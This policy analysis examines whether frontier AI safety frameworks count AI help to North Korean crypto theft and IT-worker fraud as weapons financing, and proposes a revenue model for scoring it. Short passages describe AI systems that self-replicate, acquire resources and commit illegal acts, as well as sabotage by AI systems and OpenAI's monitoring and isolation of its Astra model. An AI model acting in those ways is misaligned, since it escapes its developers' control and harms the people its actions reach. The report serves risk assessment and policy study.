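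OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers what the company considers the gravest risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published the second framework in May 2026, it said the first remained the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In November, it described new safety reviews for each stage of a model's development in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but no new version of the *Preparedness Framework* seems to have appeared.

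Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to a regulator's framework, though companies choose whether to sign it. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the EU's AI Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way.

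ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must pay particular attention to cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Framework | Risk categories | Who might cause the harm | Harm that counts, and how much | Money from crime as a path to weapons |
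|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement; nuclear weapons only as a research topic | Novices and experts for biological weapons, professional hackers for cyber attacks, or the model itself | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Novices and experts for biological weapons, small organisations for cyber attacks, or the model itself | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in one incident | Not mentioned, but "acquisition" of weapons counts |
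| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | People with basic technical training, well-funded teams, states, or the model itself | Catastrophes such as the destabilisation of global systems; no general figure | Not mentioned, but help to "obtain" chemical or biological weapons counts |
| EU Code | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and others the company identifies | Malicious actors in general, or the model itself | Harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society; no general figure | Not one of the four named risks |

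Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also addresses "severe risks", which the company describes in general terms. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the April update but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind would therefore largely decide for itself whether an indirect harm is severe enough to count.

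Meta tested its Muse Spark model in 2026 under an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which includes threat models and thresholds for releasing a model. This approach is now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements.

### How weapons financing falls between the categories

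Companies that test for weapons risk mostly check whether a model supplies expertise. OpenAI requires strong safeguards if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons. It measures this uplift against what novices could do with the tools of 2021. Its tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. They include buying ingredients online, but OpenAI doesn't describe any test of whether a model helps the buyer raise the money.

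In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes a team that already has millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. It considers whether a model could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Helping the team steal the money would therefore not bring a model any closer to the threshold.

Nuclear weapons get less attention. OpenAI treats them as a research topic, partly because much of the necessary information is classified and partly because building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. These physical barriers give good reason to doubt that a chatbot could help a novice build a bomb. They are less reassuring about North Korea, which already has engineers and a reactor and has conducted six nuclear tests. It probably needs foreign parts more than technical explanations.

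Cyber tests measure whether a model can break into computers. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI's examples of the catastrophes that could result include attacks on military and industrial systems, but not theft from a cryptocurrency exchange. The score doesn't depend on how a thief uses the stolen money.

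These tests may also miss part of how North Korea steals. The Bybit and Binance thefts depended on deceiving people, and a model could help write convincing messages from a fake recruiter without being able to break into anything. OpenAI studies whether models can deceive people as part of an attack, but under the heading of "long-range autonomy", meaning a model that acts without human direction, whereas North Korea's hackers direct their own deceptions. If a model let them deceive many more people, OpenAI could argue that the model had removed a bottleneck and reached the High level, but the published definition leaves this unclear.

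Job fraud is even further from the main categories. OpenAI does not list it as a category in either document. The Preparedness Framework used to include persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles persuasion through usage rules and by investigating people who break them. Its newer document covers harmful manipulation. A false CV is manipulation in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation, but deceiving one hiring manager is unlikely to meet it. AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* describes the threshold as a model's ability to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

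Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address concerns outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore handle fraud mainly through usage rules. By contrast, Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework, from 2025, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. The harm it covered was the victims' losses, not anything the fraudsters might buy with the money.

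Usage rules have some effect, since companies have used them to ban North Korean IT workers and hackers. But a company mostly enforces them after it has released a model and noticed suspicious behaviour. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company is supposed to show that its safeguards will work before releasing it. No company seems to have a threshold that would require this for the kind of fraud North Korea commits.

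### Whether indirect harm can count

None of these frameworks excludes indirect harm. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI monitors a danger most closely only if it meets five criteria. The first is a plausible causal path from the AI model to severe harm. The path may have several steps, so one through theft, laundering and procurement could qualify.

The other four criteria are harder for weapons financing to meet:

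- **Measurable.** Testers would need an evaluation that closely tracks the harm. They can measure hacking ability, but nobody can measure how much a stolen dollar adds to North Korea's arsenal.
- **Severe.** A nuclear attack would easily meet this criterion. An ordinary theft would not.
- **Net new.** The result must be impossible with the tools of 2021. North Korea was already stealing cryptocurrency and building nuclear weapons by then. However, OpenAI also counts results that were previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so much cheaper or larger thefts might qualify.
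- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm must either follow at once or be impossible to prevent later. Laundering takes months, and companies froze 44% of the Binance money. A finished warhead is harder to undo, but the theft is only one of many things that have to happen before North Korea can build it.

Weapons financing therefore fails the second criterion at present and probably the fifth. OpenAI could still study it as a research topic, a label OpenAI uses for dangers it cannot yet measure well. The nuclear research topic is fairly broad and includes significantly accelerating "the development of or access to a nuclear threat while remaining undetected". Extra money for parts could accelerate development, but the world has known about North Korea's programme for decades. It is unclear whether OpenAI means that the programme must remain undetected or only the help from AI.

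In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI counts a risk if a model would "materially contribute" to the required level of deaths or losses. The contribution can be indirect, and the CBRN category includes acquiring weapons or materials as well as designing them. Taken literally, this could cover a model that helped someone steal money to buy a weapon. But OpenAI's levels for scoring CBRN risk refer only to expertise and laboratory work on biological and chemical weapons, so a model that raised money for missile parts would not move up a level.

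Anthropic similarly refers to helping people "create/obtain" chemical or biological weapons, and "obtain" could include buying them. This has little relevance to North Korea, which spends the money mainly on missiles and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more relevant. It lists weapons development among the fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, and recommends that a developer whose model reaches the threshold show that no users, even those backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That recommendation is broad enough to include money. However, it applies only once AI can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

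The EU Code is the most open of these frameworks, because companies must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. A company could identify weapons financing as a risk to public security and write a threat model for it. But nothing in the four named categories would prompt this, and a company already testing for four demanding categories has little reason to add a fifth.

### How large a theft has to be

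OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its bar for economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which means at least $200 billion. The Binance theft was about 3% of that, and TRM's total for all North Korean thefts since 2017, $12.8 billion, is about 6%. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

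The Frontier Governance Framework sets a bar of $1 billion, which is at least 200 times lower. Binance lost more than six times that amount, or about three and a half times after subtracting the frozen coins. The Bybit theft would also qualify, but the Ronin theft, at about $620 million, would not. OpenAI could therefore count another theft like the one at Binance as a severe harm without considering weapons, as long as its model had materially contributed. Nobody has publicly shown that any model materially contributed to the Binance theft.

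The same change in the threshold makes no difference to job fraud, because OpenAI counts only losses from a single incident and the wages came from a very large number of employers. The MSMT's highest estimate of what all North Korea's IT workers earned in 2024 is $800 million, and even twice that total would not meet the threshold. Small monthly payments can add up to a sum as useful to North Korea as a large theft without ever being counted.

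OpenAI allows for adding up small crimes in one case. Another of its research topics is a model that can survive and copy itself, acquire resources, and commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. Those acts can include ones a person told the model to commit, but the topic is about models that keep themselves running, so IT workers who use a chatbot to write code don't fit it.

A missile or nuclear weapon could kill enough people to exceed any of these thresholds, but it is difficult to attribute those deaths to a theft. OpenAI would have to show that its model materially contributed to a particular attack through stolen money that North Korea had mixed with its other income. The theft itself is easy to attribute, but it is often too small to meet the thresholds.

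### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical level. It began releasing Astra two days later.

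Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update. In the meantime, OpenAI tightened its controls by moving work on Astra into more isolated computer systems, monitoring everything the model did with software tools, and pausing work that did not yet meet the new standard. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

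Most of these measures protect against a model that misbehaves inside OpenAI. To stop outsiders from misusing a model, the company trains it to refuse dangerous requests, watches for suspicious use, and gives trusted customers more access than others. It also suggests checking customers' identities. North Korean IT workers have years of practice at passing such checks with rented identities, so access rules may stop them less reliably than they stop other criminals.

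Counting weapons financing would probably change little about how OpenAI treats Astra's hacking abilities, because the model is already at the highest level and its score can't rise further. It might matter more for a weaker model that falls just short of the High level but could still help hackers rob a small exchange. It might also matter more at Anthropic, which bans users for hacking but has no separate cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

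Fraud is different because the most useful abilities are ordinary. A North Korean IT worker needs a model to write decent code and polite messages, and models could do both long before Astra. If developers counted these workers' wages as weapons financing, they would have to consider safeguards for abilities that no threshold currently covers. Those safeguards would be hard to design because a North Korean's request for help with a programming task can be identical to an honest employee's.

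### The case for keeping the categories separate

Scoring cyber and weapons risk separately allows clearer tests. A tester can give a model a copy of a well-defended network and record whether it gets in, and another tester can repeat the attempt. To score the same model's contribution to North Korea's missiles, testers would also have to estimate how much thieves lose in laundering, how much Russia pays in cash and what Kim Jong Un would cut if he had less money. Two careful testers could easily reach very different answers, and a company that wanted to release a model could choose the estimates that gave it a lower risk score. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls, and adding a long chain of financial guesses would make those definitions less precise.

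Biology specialists design OpenAI's biological tests, and the company says it can't study nuclear weapons fully without access to classified information. Judging the link between cyber theft and weapons funding would require specialists in sanctions, money laundering and North Korean procurement, as well as intelligence that only governments have. An AI company could hire some of these specialists, but it could seldom check whether their judgements were right. Governments are better placed to judge the link and to act on it by sanctioning traders and freezing accounts.

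A score can count a theft from an exchange such as Binance as both economic damage and weapons financing, because the exchange's customers or owners suffer one harm and people within range of a missile face another. The objection that this counts the same theft twice is therefore only partly convincing. It would be a mistake, though, to add the $6.3 billion to a score for economic damage and then use the same figure to measure weapons risk, since most of the money may never reach the weapons programmes.

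A better argument against counting financing as uplift is that the category has no obvious limit. Almost anything a model does well can help somebody earn money. North Korea's legal exports include wigs and processed feathers, and a model that designed better wigs might bring the country some hard currency, but nobody would want to put that model under weapons safeguards. Supporters of counting theft can reply that theft is illegal and selling wigs is not. But North Korean IT workers make most of their money by doing real programming under false names. Anyone writing a rule that covered their wages would have to explain why programming counts and wig design doesn't. One possible reason is that the workers have to deceive someone to get paid.

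The drawback of the present division is that nobody has to consider the whole path from AI assistance to revenue to weapons. A cyber specialist can correctly report that a model is below the High level, while a weapons specialist correctly reports that it provides no new knowledge about missiles. The staff who enforce usage rules may ban the North Koreans they find, but they don't have to estimate how much the others earn. This gap matters more for job fraud than for a theft like the one at Binance. Stronger hacking abilities already lead to stronger safeguards, whatever the thief wants to buy, but job fraud can bring in a few hundred million dollars a year without help from a model that reaches any threshold.

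## Ways to count weapons financing in an AI uplift score

To include weapons financing in a score, an assessor would need to estimate how much extra money AI brings North Korea and how much of it reaches the weapons programmes. Nobody has published either estimate, but a simple model shows which figures the estimates depend on.

### A simple revenue model

The model has two formulas:

Usable revenue = attempts × success rate × average take × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − laundering cost)

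Extra weapons money = rise in usable revenue due to AI × share that reaches weapons

| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Separate efforts to rob a company in a year | Very little |
| Success rate | Share of attempts in which coins leave the victim's wallets | Very little |
| Average take | Value stolen per successful theft, at that day's prices | Good, but a few thefts dominate the average |
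| Share frozen | Part of the haul that companies freeze before the thieves can spend it | Good for the largest thefts: about 3% for Bybit and 44% for Binance |
| Laundering cost | Part of the rest that goes on fees, brokers' discounts and poor prices | No reliable figure |
| Rise due to AI | Usable revenue with AI minus usable revenue without it | No direct measurement |
| Share that reaches weapons | Extra weapons spending for each extra dollar of usable revenue | No reliable figure |

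The last definition allows for fungibility, because it leaves out purchases that North Korea would have made anyway.

Attempts are hard to count because victims seldom publish failed attacks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, or for the breaches that resulted. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If one more got through, the success rate would be about 2%. But a "threat" in Binance's count could be anything from one false CV to a campaign lasting months.

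An assessor can avoid this problem by starting with the total stolen, which is the product of the first three terms, but the total doesn't show how AI helped. If AI led to 10% more attempts, a 10% higher success rate and a 3% larger average take, the total would rise by about 25%, but each change would be too small to notice in one year's thefts.

The terms also affect one another. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. Attackers therefore tend to ignore software with few users. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, attackers may start to target such software, which would raise the number of attempts but lower the average take.

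The revenue formula leaves out the cost of an attack. That cost would matter for an ordinary criminal gang, but North Korea can pay its hackers in won, so the omission should make little difference to the estimate of how much hard currency it gains.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose North Korea would steal $2 billion a year without AI, close to Chainalysis's total for 2025, and AI adds 25%, or $500 million. Suppose also that laundering costs 20% of the stolen funds that companies don't freeze.

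If 3% of the extra $500 million is frozen, $485 million is left, and laundering reduces that to $388 million. If 40% of the remainder reaches the weapons programmes, they gain about $155 million a year. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| | 10% reaches weapons | 40% reaches weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 3% frozen | $39 million | $155 million |
| 44% frozen | $22 million | $90 million |

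The 40% in this example is the share of the stolen money that goes to weapons, whereas the Panel of Experts' figure was a share of the cost of the weapons programmes. Uncertainty about how much of the stolen money goes to weapons accounts for much of the sevenfold range in the table.

In this example, freezing affects usable revenue more than AI does. When the frozen share rises from 3% to 44%, the thieves keep 56% of their haul instead of 97%, so they would have to steal 73% more to keep the same amount. If AI raised the amount stolen by 25% while the frozen share rose that much, usable revenue would fall from $1.55 billion to $1.12 billion. This depends on what the hackers steal, because bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them. Exchanges can freeze only the coins that reach accounts they control.

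The example also assumes that AI increases large and small thefts by the same percentage. The Bybit theft accounted for about $1.46 billion of the roughly $2 billion that North Korean hackers stole in 2025. If AI had added 25% to everything except Bybit, the hackers would have gained about $135 million more, and the highest result in the table would fall from $155 million to about $42 million. An assessor therefore needs to know which thefts AI helps with as well as the average effect.

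The same 10% and 40% assumptions can be applied to IT workers' wages. If AI accounts for $70 million to $160 million of those wages and North Korean state bodies receive half, the weapons programmes would gain between $3.5 million and $32 million. The actual share that goes to weapons may be higher for wages than for thefts, because several of the bodies that employ IT workers build weapons.

### What published models estimate

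Of these assumptions, AI's 25% contribution matters most to an uplift score. No published model seems to estimate it for a state that steals cryptocurrency for income, but several estimate how much AI adds to cyber crime in general.

These methods need a baseline. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cyber crime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of about 10,000 adults, which yield roughly $200 billion each, then adds $100 billion for spending on defence. On this baseline, AI would add $100 billion a year if it increased cyber crime by 20%, and $1 billion if it increased it by 0.2%.

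This baseline is not well suited to North Korea. It excludes harm to national security, so it can't include weapons financing. The British survey had cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so it could easily miss something as rare as the Binance theft. Lukosiute and colleagues also warn that their total is too uncertain for anyone to detect AI's effect in it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the $500 billion baseline to estimate how much harm AI adds. They divided cyber crime into ten pathways. For each, they multiplied the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack. They did this with and without AI and took the difference. If anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the added harm would be $67.9 billion a year, or about 14% of the baseline.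 About 73% of it would come from low-skill crime such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware.

They describe their inputs as illustrative. They chose the figures for each pathway so that the total matched $500 billion. The large share of low-skill crime is therefore an assumption rather than a finding. They also left out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

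Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, relied more on expert judgement. They wrote nine scenarios and estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage in each. For one scenario, ransomware against a small company, nine security experts estimated how these numbers would change as AI solved harder test problems. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model in place of the experts. They then ran a simulation that drew random values from the estimates to produce a range of yearly losses.

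With the AI systems of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven scenarios and fell in two: ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable state hackers. Murray and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so the seven rises don't show how often it does. The two falls may not be real. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled hackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

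Smaller studies have produced very different figures. Experts at a workshop described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) thought the models of the time might raise the likelihood of a successful malware attack by 5–10%, but much stronger models have since appeared. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated that expected yearly damage from worms (self-spreading malware) would rise two- to fivefold if AI that could help attackers write them became widely available.

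Damage from worms is also a poor guide to what the attackers earn. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that the American government blamed on North Korea, may have cost its victims as much as $10 billion, but its makers collected well under $1 million in ransom. Using damage estimates to judge weapons financing would therefore greatly exaggerate the importance of an attack like WannaCry.

The 25% in the worked example falls within the wide range of these estimates, but they are too different from one another, and from North Korean theft, to support it. AI's contribution may also change with the victims' defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an attacker can use AI to weaken a company's defences, so the attacker gains more from investing in AI when the company has invested more in defence. If the model is right, even a good estimate would go out of date when either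 side changed its spending.

### Why dollars don't measure mass harm

An assessor who accepts the figure of $155 million a year needs to know how much the money changes the chance of an attack or the number of people who could die before comparing it with the risk from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Anyone scoring the uplift would first have to estimate what the money buys. If the foreign parts for a missile cost $1 million, North Korea could buy parts for 155 missiles, but at $10 million each it could buy parts for only 15. If its own factories can't make enough fuel or engines, the money might not lead to any more missiles.

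He would then have to estimate the effects of the extra missiles, which nobody can reliably quantify. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so another missile might add little to the number of people it could kill, or it might be the one that gets past a missile defence system. A larger arsenal could make Kim Jong Un bolder, or make him feel safer and less likely to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

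Some of the money may also go to weapons that a score for mass harm wouldn't cover. According to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*, Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX ties North Korea's progress with drones directly to the thefts and IT worker schemes. Even if he is right, an assessor would have to decide whether ordinary military drones belong in the same score as nuclear missiles.

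Anterola and colleagues had a similar problem with biological weapons, where fewer steps separate an AI model's help from the deaths. They chose deaths rather than dollars as the unit of harm, but didn't estimate a number because there was too little evidence. An assessor of weapons financing could reasonably report a range of extra dollars, but would have to invent most of the numbers needed to convert that range into an estimate of deaths.

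### Four ways to score it

| Option | What the assessor does | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave scores alone | Tests hacking and weapons expertise separately | Existing tests | Misses job fraud that requires no dangerous ability |
| Raise the severity of cyber crime and fraud | Gives losses more weight, or adds up small losses over a year | Yearly losses and the share that goes to weapons-building states | Gives extra weight mainly to crimes that pay for no weapons |
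| Assess the whole chain | Estimates each step from the AI's help to weapons money | Every term in the revenue model, with and without AI | Makes guesses look like measurements |
| Set safeguards by actor | Tests how well a company keeps North Korea's hackers, IT workers and facilitators from using the model | Error rates of identity checks, and data on stolen accounts and resold access | Lets in people with rented identities and shuts out some honest users |

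Leaving the scores alone does the least harm in the case of hacking. The extra $500 million of theft in the worked example is less than 1% of the $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues estimate. If their figure is even roughly right, ordinary cyber crime already justifies strong safeguards.

They also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on money. A company would strengthen its safeguards once its model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed compute limit. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. But a chatbot could fail every attempt, and so never set off the trigger, while still helping an unskilled programmer keep his job.

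Raising the severity of all cyber crime would target North Korea very poorly. The $2 billion it steals each year is about 0.4% of the $500 billion baseline, so counting each of those dollars ten times would raise the total by less than 4%. An assessor could instead give extra weight only to cryptocurrency theft, where North Korea's share is much larger, but they would still have to choose the weight without good evidence.

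Adding up small losses would be more useful for job fraud. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that companies' focus on single catastrophes can lead them to overlook harm that builds up over many incidents. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's 2025 framework, which offers a possible template. In one of its scenarios, AI runs a long scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for such services. A tester could check whether a model does this and what it costs.

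Tests of obvious fraud may miss what North Korean IT workers do. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) tested models by asking for criminal help over several messages, in scenarios that police and policy officials had checked. The models gave little useful information when testers used no advanced tricks to get round their safeguards. An IT worker doesn't need such tricks to get help with an employer's code.

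The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the methods, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. To assess the whole chain, a company would extend such a scenario through laundering to the purchase of weapons parts. Jackson and colleagues recommend modelling cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each step depends on others. Analysts can update these networks as evidence arrives. If stablecoin issuers began freezing coins faster, for instance, an analyst could change that part of the network and recalculate the result.

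Errors in the terms multiply. If an assessor knows each of five terms only to within a factor of two either way, the highest possible result is 1,024 times the lowest. The errors would probably partly cancel out, but the range could still be about twentyfold. Experts may also struggle to answer the questions. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of this kind of modelling, a critic suggested asking experts directly about the outcome instead of about each step. One of the modellers acknowledged that some experts had found the test problems irrelevant to the attack steps they were estimating.

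Safeguards aimed at particular actors don't require an estimate of how much money reaches weapons. UN sanctions already give companies a reason to keep North Korea's hackers and IT workers away from their models, but recognising them is harder. Rented identities can get past checks, and stricter checks could exclude honest freelancers in poor countries. These safeguards also stop working once a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

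Anterola and colleagues calculate that, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The percentage depends on their illustrative inputs, and nobody has shown that any existing system meets it. Auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often users evade monitoring, and how often people gain access through stolen accounts or intermediaries.

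For now, it is probably best to keep the existing scores and test safeguards against North Korea's known methods. A tester could try to open an account with a consenting person's documents and home internet connection, as a facilitator would. Governments have the best intelligence on laundering and procurement, so they could occasionally assess the whole chain from theft to weapons procurement. They should report the result separately, as a range.

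### Objections

Counting revenue may include too much, since IT workers also earn money with ordinary tools such as Excel. An assessor could limit the category to sanctioned actors who earn money by theft or deception and count a model only if denying them access would noticeably reduce their income.

The last condition excludes Excel, because the workers could easily switch to another spreadsheet. But it may also exclude most chatbots, because the workers could switch to a model they download and run themselves. The objection is therefore strong for ordinary coding help, but weaker for a model that is far better at hacking than anything else available, at least until others catch up.

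Double counting is a problem only if the assessor adds the victims' losses to the money for weapons. Anterola and colleagues face a similar problem because stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, and they suggest counting harm only at the end points of a diagram. For weapons financing, the diagram would have one end point for the victims' losses and another for the weapons, each measured in its own unit.

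Critics can also object that North Korea is a single case, a state that already had a weapons programme when it began stealing cryptocurrency. This is a good reason not to apply its figures to other actors. A terrorist group with $100 million would still need scientists, materials and somewhere to work, whereas North Korea already has factories that can use the money. But because North Korea already has the weapons, the same money also makes less difference to what it can do. A single case can still deserve attention if the possible harm is large enough, but a general category for weapons financing would rest on very little evidence, which is another reason to prefer safeguards aimed at North Korea.

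Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how AI uplift varies with an attacker's skill. In their models, low-skill phishing gained the most and elite espionage appeared to lose, which fits the plausible view that an elite unit gains less than a novice because it already has most of the skills. Other scenarios didn't fit a simple ranking by skill.

Even if elite hackers gain less in percentage terms, they may gain more money, since a 5% improvement for hackers who steal $2 billion a year is worth $100 million. North Korea also has many people with less skill, including some of its IT workers, so the objection applies much more to TraderTraitor than to the whole country.
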